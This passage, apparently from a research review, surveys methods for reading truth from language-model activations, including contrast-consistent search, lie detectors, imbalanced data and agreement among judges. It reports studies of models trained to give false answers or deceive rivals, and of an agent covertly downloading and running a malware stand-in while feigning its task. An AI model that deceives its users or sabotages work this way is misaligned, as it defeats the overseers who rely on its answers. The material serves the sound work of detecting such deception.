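Even a very accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe can turn informative activations into correct answers that play no part in the model's behaviour. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore want evidence both that a probe can read the information and that the model uses it.

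### When a probe contradicts the model's output

If a probe finds the right answer when the model's output is wrong, it is tempting to conclude that the model knew better. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with probes trained on labels. They considered three explanations:

- The output is confident and wrong, while the probe is merely uncertain.
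- The probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.
- The probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.

Liu and colleagues label the third case "deception", but don't claim that the models intend to deceive anyone. It was common in only one of their three datasets, CREAK, a collection of true and false factual claims. The models' outputs were right only 50% to 51% of the time on CREAK, and the researchers believe a better prompt could have changed the pattern. The probes also made many errors on this dataset.

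On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-J's output was 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%. A weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%, so the output evidently contained some information that the probe lacked. Combining the two should not have helped if the probe had measured the model's real beliefs and the output had only distorted them.

Some of the probes' advantage also came from training on labels. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled questions, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but did 1.7 points worse than the probe on the third dataset. A disagreement between a probe and a model's output is therefore weak evidence of a hidden belief.

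### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight base models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to judge a sum correct in "Bob" prompts if its first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

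In the main test, the researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a situation where people can check only easy questions and the model answers some hard ones falsely. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers predicted the right answers with an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.87 for one trained on correct labels from Alice's prompts. The table shows how much of this gap each method recovered on average.

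| Probe | Fitted on | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, with contrast pairs | Alice, easy questions | 75% |
| Labelled, without contrast pairs | Alice, easy questions | 68% |
| CCS | Alice, easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice, easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, both names | 15% |
| Top principal component | All questions, both names | 36% |

Mallen and colleagues still used labels to decide which direction meant true in the label-free probes, and to choose the layer. All six probes gave some information about the right answers in Bob's prompts. The main attraction of label-free probes is that they can be trained on questions nobody can check, but they did much worse when the researchers fitted them on all the questions. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods did not benefit directly from working without labels.

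One likely reason is that the right answer and the character's answer are identical in Alice's prompts, so a probe that finds either will match the truth there. In the mixture they differ whenever Bob makes an error, and unlabelled data doesn't indicate which to follow. The wording of the questions also mattered. When the prompts for Mistral 7B varied widely in style, CCS recovered none of the gap and the top principal component recovered 6%, compared with 83% for the labelled probe with contrast pairs.

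Probes in the middle layers usually found the right answer whichever name was in the prompt, while labelled probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. When fitted on Alice's answers, CCS and the top principal component rarely switched to Bob's. Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of late layers may therefore have made their tests harder.

It remains unclear whose beliefs these probes found, because the right answers are also Alice's answers. A probe that works in Bob's prompts may have found what Alice would say. This makes no practical difference as long as Alice is always right, but the probe's success doesn't show that the model has beliefs separate from those of its characters.

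### Truth or the expected answer?

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly a probe trained only on truthful answers can fail. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the value and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model until it gave a false answer to every test question from a rival.

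With an ally, the secret value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained to predict one receives the same labels as a probe trained to predict the other, and the data cannot distinguish the two. With a rival, the secret value and the expected answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for one and its AUROC for the other must add to 1.

At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value when the model faced a rival, so it predicted the expected false answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on labelled examples of both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including rivals, but its score shows that the secret value was still present. A score far below chance is therefore not evidence that the truth is hidden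 in or missing from a model's activations.

Testing the probe on more truthful answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on new questions from allies, but on the same questions from rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Including labelled examples of false answers fixes the problem, but people who have not yet caught a model lying may not have any.

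The successful probe may also have read little more than a copy of the value in the prompt. When Jayabahu changed the model's activations along that probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested. The information was easy to read, but there was little sign that the model used it as it should use a belief.

### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

A lie detector and a truth detector have slightly different aims, because someone can mislead without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) cites a court case in which a man was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one, which was true but concealed that he had had one too. Berger trained probes on labelled true and false statements, and they flagged 79% to 84% of lies in three models, but only 47%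 to 57% of misleading statements that were not false. Missing these statements is a weakness in a lie detector, but a perfect truth detector wouldn't flag any of them.

To test whether a detector finds a model's beliefs, researchers need to know what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to deceive often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. This makes both good and bad results from earlier detectors hard to interpret, so the researchers built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning, and checked that the beliefs carried over to other tasks.

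Cooney and colleagues tested two trained activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's reasoning. When they prompted 31 models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models with verified beliefs, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge's accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was 82%. That figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the models, since they had verified the beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

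In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) established a model's beliefs for factual lies as Ren and colleagues had, by comparing its answers under pressure with its neutral ones. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings, including false claims of inability and agreement with a user's mistakes. After they trained Google's Gemma 3 models on these labels to recognize lies, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

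A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about lies, without training it on labelled examples. This doesn't show that it could inspect its own beliefs, because models generally did better when asked whether another AI had lied in a transcript than when asked about themselves. A careful outside reader could also notice many of the same contradictions.

The labels were uncertain, since a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that the prompt may sometimes change what a model believes. A model playing a company's press officer might contradict its earlier neutral answer because it represents the facts differently while playing that role. If so, the neutral answer is the wrong standard for judging whether the later one is a lie, and a detector trained on such labels may learn to recognize a change of role.

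## What happens when most statements are true, or some have no answer?

Researchers have mostly tested label-free probes on data in which about half of the statements are true and every statement has a definite answer. Real data rarely look like this. Most of the commands that a coding agent runs are harmless, so a search for harmful ones has to work with very unbalanced data. Other datasets include questions that nobody can settle, such as how the law should treat gun ownership, and a good probe would leave those undecided.

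### Why lopsided data should hurt a probe

CCS and the top principal component both depend on subtracting the "Yes" average from the "Yes" texts and the "No" average from the "No" texts, which removes the effect of the endings. If most claims are correct, most "Yes" texts are true and most "No" texts are false, so the subtraction also removes much of the difference between true and false.

Suppose that one activation is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and that a share q of the claims is correct. The "Yes" text is true whenever the claim is correct, so the "Yes" texts average

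q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Subtracting this average leaves 2(1 − q) for a correct claim and −2q for an incorrect one. The variance that truth contributes is therefore

q · [2(1 − q)]² + (1 − q) · (2q)² = 4q(1 − q)

The "No" texts have the same variance, with the signs reversed.

| Share of correct claims | Average of "Yes" texts | Correct claim after subtraction | Incorrect claim after subtraction | Variance from truth |
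|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.80 | +0.20 | −1.80 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.98 | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

When 99% of the statements are true, an unrelated feature that divides the data evenly needs to contribute only ±0.2 to have the same variance as truth, because 0.2² = 0.04. The top principal component would follow any feature stronger than that.

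CCS has a similar problem. Suppose it gives this activation a weight of 5. When the data are balanced, every pair gets probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and the loss is close to zero. When 99% of the claims are correct, nearly all pairs get 0.525 and 0.475, and their loss is about 0.23. A weight 50 times as large would push the probabilities back toward 0 and 1, but it would also magnify any noise in the activation.

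Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using only balanced data. In the 2023 post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays objected that a method that needs balanced data is not truly unsupervised, since nobody can balance true and false claims without knowing which are which. They found that the problem extends to every label-free method based on contrast pairs. Calibrated prompting also needs balanced data, because it gives each answer half the time. If 99% of claims were true, it could be right at most 51% of the time.

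### Solutions that are all right or all wrong

As part of their stress test, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems in the training data from 0% to 100%. They then used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set. Subtracting the wrong average from every test example doesn't change the ranking, so a low AUROC means training found the wrong direction.

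When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and the top principal component did much worse than with balanced data, as the derivation predicts. But when all were incorrect, both did about as well as with balanced data, or better. This contradicts the derivation, because 4q(1 − q) is zero at both q = 0 and q = 1. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it.

The assumption that all incorrect solutions have the same activation may be wrong. Incorrect solutions range from a slip in the last line to complete nonsense, and the model may represent some of them as correct. The model's representation of truth would then vary even among incorrect solutions, while correct solutions might be more alike. This would fit the results, but the experiment doesn't test it. Until someone tests it, users can't assume that another mostly false dataset is safe just because this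 one was.

### Finding rare malicious commands

The study's more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands from an earlier security experiment. In the safe sequences, an AI agent carried out an assigned task, while in the malicious ones it pretended to do so but also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

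When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. Only the easy-to-hard probe did better. It isn't trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance can't affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version, where CCS trained on balanced data had reached 0.75. It is unclear why a probe for comparing numbers recognizes malicious commands so much better in the larger model.

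Even 0.75 may overstate how well the detectors identify malware. In 58% of the safe sequences, at least one command came from a weaker model that the security system had used as a substitute, and none of the malicious sequences contained such a command. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands, with no ability to identify malware, would rank 58% of the safe sequences above every malicious one and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79.

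Labels don't fully solve the problem of imbalance either. If every training example is safe, every label is the same and a labelled probe has nothing to compare. If a few are malicious, it has to estimate what they have in common from very little data. A simple labelled probe takes the average activations of each class and uses the difference as its direction. For N examples, the variance of that difference due to noise is proportional to

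1/(qN) + 1/((1 − q)N) = 1/(N · q(1 − q))

At q = 0.99 this is about 25 times as large as at q = 0.5. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds that the noise grows with the number of activations, so larger models get noisier directions from severely imbalanced data. Larger models could then wrongly appear to represent a property less clearly. A small dataset is much less of a problem than an imbalanced one. In the paper's experiments, eight items brought the direction to 97% of its best possible alignment.

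### Questions without a settled answer

Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods would be suitably unsure by mixing solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims about what ought to be done, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good detector would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between.

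They measured this with relative confidence. Let G be the scores on the mathematics, P the scores on the political claims, and X an equal mixture of the two. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

where μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. The measure is the share of the total variation that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions. The table shows four invented cases, in all of which the mathematics scores are +1 for half of the solutions and −1 for the other half.

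| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +3 | 18% |

A detector that treats both kinds of claim alike gets 50%. The last row describes a detector that mainly separates politics from mathematics. Relative confidence doesn't depend on whether the mathematics scores are right, so it is informative only alongside the AUROC for mathematics.

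The tests used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores, which is too wide to count as undecided.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the political claims from the mathematics. Bootstrapping ranked the mathematics solutions well, but Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. An ensemble of principal components, weighted by how well each did on easy labelled data, performed poorly on the mathematics.

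A probe trained with labels did well on both measures, but its labels included a target of 0.5 for every political claim. It could have learned to output 0.5 for any text about politics, without representing whether the question had an answer. The researchers call the mixture unrealistic because the two kinds of text are very different. A harder test would mix settled and unsettled questions about the same subject.

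### How the CCS loss discourages doubt

The confidence loss clearly contributes to CCS's failure. Burns and colleagues describe it as a form of the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false, and they leave questions without clear-cut answers to future work. A sensible probe would give both texts about the same probability when a question is unsettled, but its loss would then be at least about 0.20, compared with almost zero for a confident answer either way.

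This affects which property the probe finds as well as how confident it is. Suppose half of the questions are about mathematics and the other half are political questions with no settled answer. A probe that classifies the mathematics questions perfectly and stays undecided on the political ones has an average loss of at least 0.10. A probe that answers "yes" to every mathematics question and "no" to every political one can be confident and consistent on every pair, so its loss can be close to zero. Minimizing the loss therefore favours the second probe, and CCS found roughly that kind of probe.

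Methods without a confidence loss were also overconfident, so that loss can't be the only cause. Bootstrapping, for example, uses the model's prediction of how the sentence "I think this claim is" continues. People who write about politics are rarely undecided, so a confident continuation may predict the text well even when there is no right answer.

The consistency loss also causes problems when a model has no information about a claim. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model has no support for this statement or its negation, so a probe that measured support might reasonably give both a probability of 0.1. The consistency loss would then be (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64, whereas it would be 0 if the probe gave both a probability of 0.5.

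### Rebalancing with a rough first guess

Canavan and colleagues suggest correcting imbalance by roughly labelling the training data with a weak classifier, such as simple prompting, and then resampling it so that the two classes are the same size. They did not test this. How much it helps depends on how rare the smaller class is and how accurate the weak classifier is.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 command sequences are malicious and the rough classifier correctly classifies 80% of each kind. It flags 80 malicious sequences and 1,980 safe ones. A new training set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sequences would still be only about 2% malicious, and the variance due to truth would rise from 0.04 to 0.08. Rebalancing helps more when the original imbalance is smaller. If 1,000 of the sequences were malicious, the same procedure would raise their share from 10% to 17% and the variance from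 0.36 to 0.56.

Resampling could also make matters worse if the rough classifier follows political leaning instead of truth, because it would then balance the political leanings and give them as much variance as possible. The classifier will also put every unsettled question in one group or the other. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their other challenges could undermine this repair.

Researchers could balance the data without a first guess by adding the negation of every claim, since exactly one of the two is true whenever the question has an answer. But the data would then split evenly by negation as well as by truth, and in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments CCS learned to detect negation instead of truth.

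The share of true claims matters again when a user wants a probability instead of a ranking. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, score a claim by comparing how probable its text is after a prompt that announces a factual statement and after one that announces a non-factual statement. The logarithm of the ratio is the evidence E, and the probability that the claim is true is

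σ(E + log(π / (1 − π)))

where π is the share of claims that are true. Any error in the second term carries over directly. For example, suppose that the evidence is ten to one against a claim. A user who assumes that half of all claims are true will calculate a probability of 9%. If the real share is 99%, the correct figure is 91%.

### Abstaining when in doubt

A detector could decline to judge statements with scores near the middle. This works only if the unsettled questions are the ones that get those scores. If the relative confidence is 50% and the spreads are identical, discarding the least confident half of the scores would remove half of the mathematics statements and half of the politics statements.

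Labelled examples can help a detector learn when to abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some true, some false and some about invented things. Probes trained only to tell true from false often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even with abstention thresholds set using labelled examples. A probe trained on all three kinds of statement did better and generalized better to new subjects.

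Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They scored 1.93 on a scale where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are fully separate. This casts doubt on CCS's assumption that one direction is enough. However, the statements are an imperfect stand-in for unanswerable questions, because if Staakess doesn't exist, calling the statement about it false is defensible.

Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to abstain either. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. In tests by Srey and colleagues, calibration was better in Hindi than in English (an average error of 0.06 against 0.16), but separation of true from false statements was worse (an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.78). If half the statements in a dataset are true, a detector that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated,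 but a user who abstained at 0.5 would have no judgements left.

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is in each answer and discard those with low confidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested stated confidence in four families of models and found that it was higher for fabricated answers than for correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. Discarding the least confident answers would therefore have removed mostly correct ones. A user could discard the most confident answers instead, but would need labelled answers to find out that the rule needed reversing.

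## When do label-free methods work, and what makes them work better?

The failures described so far point to five conditions for predicting truth without labels:

1. The model can do the task.
2. Truth is the most salient division in the data.
3. True and false items are both common.
4. Every item has an answer.
5. The answers or models that a method compares don't share the same errors.

No study has varied all five conditions together, so meeting them doesn't guarantee success. But for each condition, methods have failed in experiments where it was missing.

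### The model can do the task

A label-free method can only draw out what a model already represents. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues found that internal coherence maximization (ICM) did somewhat worse than ground-truth labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that larger models also represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on labelled statements about six subjects, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. With Llama 2 7B, the probes did not beat chance on any subject. They beat chance on four subjects with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with the instruction-trained version of the 70B model. The researchers therefore think the model, not the probes, caused the failures on negation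 that Levinstein and Herrmann reported.

The choice of layer may contribute just as much to failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on labelled statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers onwards ranked negated statements well.

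Knowing the relevant facts isn't always enough either. Poulis and colleagues also used claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes were nearly perfect on single cities, but a probe trained on labelled counting claims had an AUROC of only 0.82. For equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, the figure was 0.59 with one wording of the prompt. The model has to work out these answers while it reads the statement, without writing anything down. If a linear probe trained on labels can't read the result, we shouldn't expect a label-free one to. (The harder statements were also longer, and the study didn't check whether the models could answer them correctly in writing.)

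### Truth is the most salient division

Wen and colleagues built one task to make ICM fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as better. The only instruction was to judge which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM chose the poem that mentioned the sun no more often than random guessing would.

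The model could surely have recognized the word "sun", but it had no reason to connect the word with a poem's quality. A more ordinary idea of quality would have produced labels that predicted one another better. The test is extreme, because nobody could guess a private preference without being told. But a label-free method may similarly miss a little-known truth if most of the text the model learned from treats the popular answer as correct.

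Mixing different tasks in one dataset makes this condition harder to meet. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) plotted a model's activations on seven sets of questions. The activations clustered mainly by task, with biology and mathematics far from general knowledge, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. A method that looks for the largest division in such a mixture would probably separate the questions by subject instead of separating right answers from wrong ones.

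### Both kinds are common, and every item has an answer

These two conditions concern the data. Most of the evidence for them comes from Canavan and colleagues' tests on rare malicious commands and on political opinions.

The two conditions can conflict. One way to balance a dataset is to ask for comparisons, as in the Alpaca task, where the model judges whether response A is better than response B. If the order is random, about half of the claims are true, however good or bad the responses are. Suppose that 1% of command sequences are malicious and a user asks which of two random sequences is more suspicious. The claims are balanced, but in about 98% of the pairs both sequences are safe, so the question has no good answer for those pairs.

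### What can independent judges add?

Methods that compare answers can detect an error only if another answer contradicts it. Independent judges provide such disagreement, and comparing their answers can also show how accurate each judge is.

Suppose that three judges of unknown accuracy, A, B and C, label the same claims. They could be people, models or detectors. Assume that each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, and that their errors are independent given the truth. This means that once we know whether a claim is true, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did.

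Count a vote of "true" as +1 and a vote of "false" as −1. The product of two votes is then +1 when the judges agree and −1 when they disagree. For a judge with accuracy p, define the margin a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If the accuracies of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their margins are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. With independent errors, the average product of two judges' votes equals the product of their margins:

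c(A, B) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

c(A, C) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

c(B, C) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

These averages equal the correlations between the judges' votes if each judge votes "true" half the time. A user can compute them without labels. For example, A and B agree on 62% of claims and disagree on 38%, so their average is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24.

To find A's margin, multiply the two correlations that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't:

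c(A, B) · c(A, C) / c(B, C) = a(A)²

The margins of B and C cancel out. A's accuracy is therefore

(1 + √(0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32)) / 2 = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8

Two judges wouldn't be enough to determine their accuracies, because a correlation of 0.24 fits accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 but also 1 and 0.62. With three judges, the square root could still be −0.6, which would make A's accuracy 0.2. Judges with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 would agree with one another exactly as often as those in the example, so the user has to assume that the judges do better than chance, which is the orientation problem again.

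In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which allows each judge to have different error rates for different kinds of case. Their example was doctors assessing the same patients. The method starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

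Combining independent judges doesn't necessarily improve accuracy by much. In the example, the majority vote of A, B and C is right 90.2% of the time, hardly more than C alone. The larger benefit is that the user finds out which judge is best.

### A shared misconception breaks the calculation

Suppose that all three judges make the same mistake on a fifth of the claims because of popular myths, and are as accurate as before on the rest. They always agree about the myths, so the three correlations rise to 0.392, 0.584 and 0.456. The same calculation now gives these results:

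| Judge | Actual accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 85% |
| B | 56% | 78% |
| C | 72% | 91% |

The judges have become less accurate, but their estimated accuracy has gone up. The calculation measures how well each judge tracks whatever the judges' votes have in common, which is now a mixture of truth and myth. Adding more judges who believe the same myths would make the estimates more precise but no more correct.

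A few labels can make this kind of estimate more useful. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined several classifiers' scores on 1,000 unlabelled examples with 20, 50 or 100 labelled ones. This method reduced the error in estimates of measures such as accuracy by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled examples alone. It also beat seven other approaches, including Dawid and Skene's.

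Their proof for a simplified case shows why so few labels can be enough. The boundary between the two groups can be found from the unlabelled examples, so labels are needed only to tell which group is which. But the proof assumes that the classifiers' scores vary independently within each group, and a shared misconception would violate that assumption too.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

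Peer prediction is a technique from economics for getting honest answers out of people when nobody can check what they say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a different participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives the score

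log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

Suppose the expert initially gives the other participant's answer a probability of 0.5. If reading the answer being scored raises that probability to 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If reading it lowers the probability to 0.3, the score is −0.51. Informative answers should therefore score higher than evasive or made-up ones.

Qiu and colleagues describe a known theorem about this score. If the participants and experts start from the same assumptions about how likely each combination of answers is, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives a higher score on average. Real models don't share all their assumptions, so Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large and varied groups.

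In one training experiment, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it again with peer prediction scores as the reward. This restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary grading was worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times as large as its grader, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times as large as the expert.

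The theorem protects against lies but not against shared mistakes, because it defines an honest answer as the one the participant privately believes, which may be false. If most of the models have learned the myth about cracking knuckles, a model that repeats it helps the expert predict the others' answers and earns a reward. The theorem also doesn't determine which label means "true". If every participant swapped "true" and "false" and the experts adjusted their predictions, everyone would earn the same reward. In practice, the usual meaning of the words probably prevents this, as it does with ICM.

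### How often do different models share errors?

The evidence on whether language models are independent enough is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that, among questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more overlap in multiple-choice tests. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers took company and architecture into account.

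Both findings can be right, because the studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly. The multiple-choice study counted only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model correctly answers 80% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of the rest, it shares only 12% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions may also encourage shared errors, since every model chooses from the same tempting wrong options.

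Such overlap can make voting nearly useless. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time.

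Models that share an error can also be confident in it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. Where the models gave the same wrong answer, each also tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but it shows that agreement between different companies' models doesn't prove an answer correct.

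### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues used the differences between models to build a better detector of self-consistent errors. After one model answers a question, a second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer. One probe scores the first model's activations and another scores the verifier's. The final score is

(1 − λ) · first model's score + λ · verifier's score

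where λ is between 0 and 1. This is cheaper than drawing many answers from a second model, because the verifier only has to read the text once.

Adding a verifier improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.10 in AUROC. The table shows the results with different verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. Without a verifier, the AUROC was 0.825.

| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
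|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The small verifiers are better evidence that a second opinion helps, because each was slightly worse than the original probe on its own but improved detection when combined with it. The one from a different model family helped more. With the large verifiers, most of the gain came from relying on a more capable model. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which gave the original model no weight.

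Tan and colleagues trained both of this detector's probes on labelled answers and used more labels to choose λ, so the detector isn't label-free. Their results show that a second model's activations contain useful information about these errors, but they don't show that anyone can extract it without labels.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two partial remedies for the problems in their stress test. One was to combine many probes, since an ensemble might include a truth direction along a later principal component even if political leaning lies along the top one. They used 128 or 256 probes, pointing either in random directions or along the leading principal components, and added up their scores in one of two ways.

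**Consensus weighting** combines probes without labels. It adds them one at a time, giving each a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This keeps the probes from cancelling one another out. However, if most of them partly track political leaning, aligning them will probably strengthen that unwanted signal.

**Easy-task weighting** uses labelled comparisons of two numbers. The weight of each probe is proportional to

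exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

where the AUROC measures how well the probe does on the comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

The other remedy was to train a single probe to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled data and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy, labelled number comparisons. The CCS loss is meant to find properties that stand out in the real task, while the easy labels are meant to rule out those unrelated to truth.

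Ensembles of principal components had the clearest success, on the PolitiFact statements, but failed on the offensive comments. CCS with added easy labels failed on both. Neither remedy solved the problem of rare malicious commands.

### Do different tasks share a truth direction?

Labels from an easy task can help on a hard one only if the same direction separates true from false on both. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

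Azizian and colleagues trained labelled probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. A probe trained on one set of general-knowledge questions usually worked on another, but most other combinations of training and test sets did much worse. Probes trained on six of the seven question sets still performed substantially worse on the seventh. Combining the probes from six sets in a weighted sum also failed to produce a good probe for the seventh.

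They compared probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even lower values for three other question sets in five models. No pair exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

Low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because probes at right angles can still give the same answers, as in Burns's reply to Roger. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a different measure, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary:

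w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ · w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

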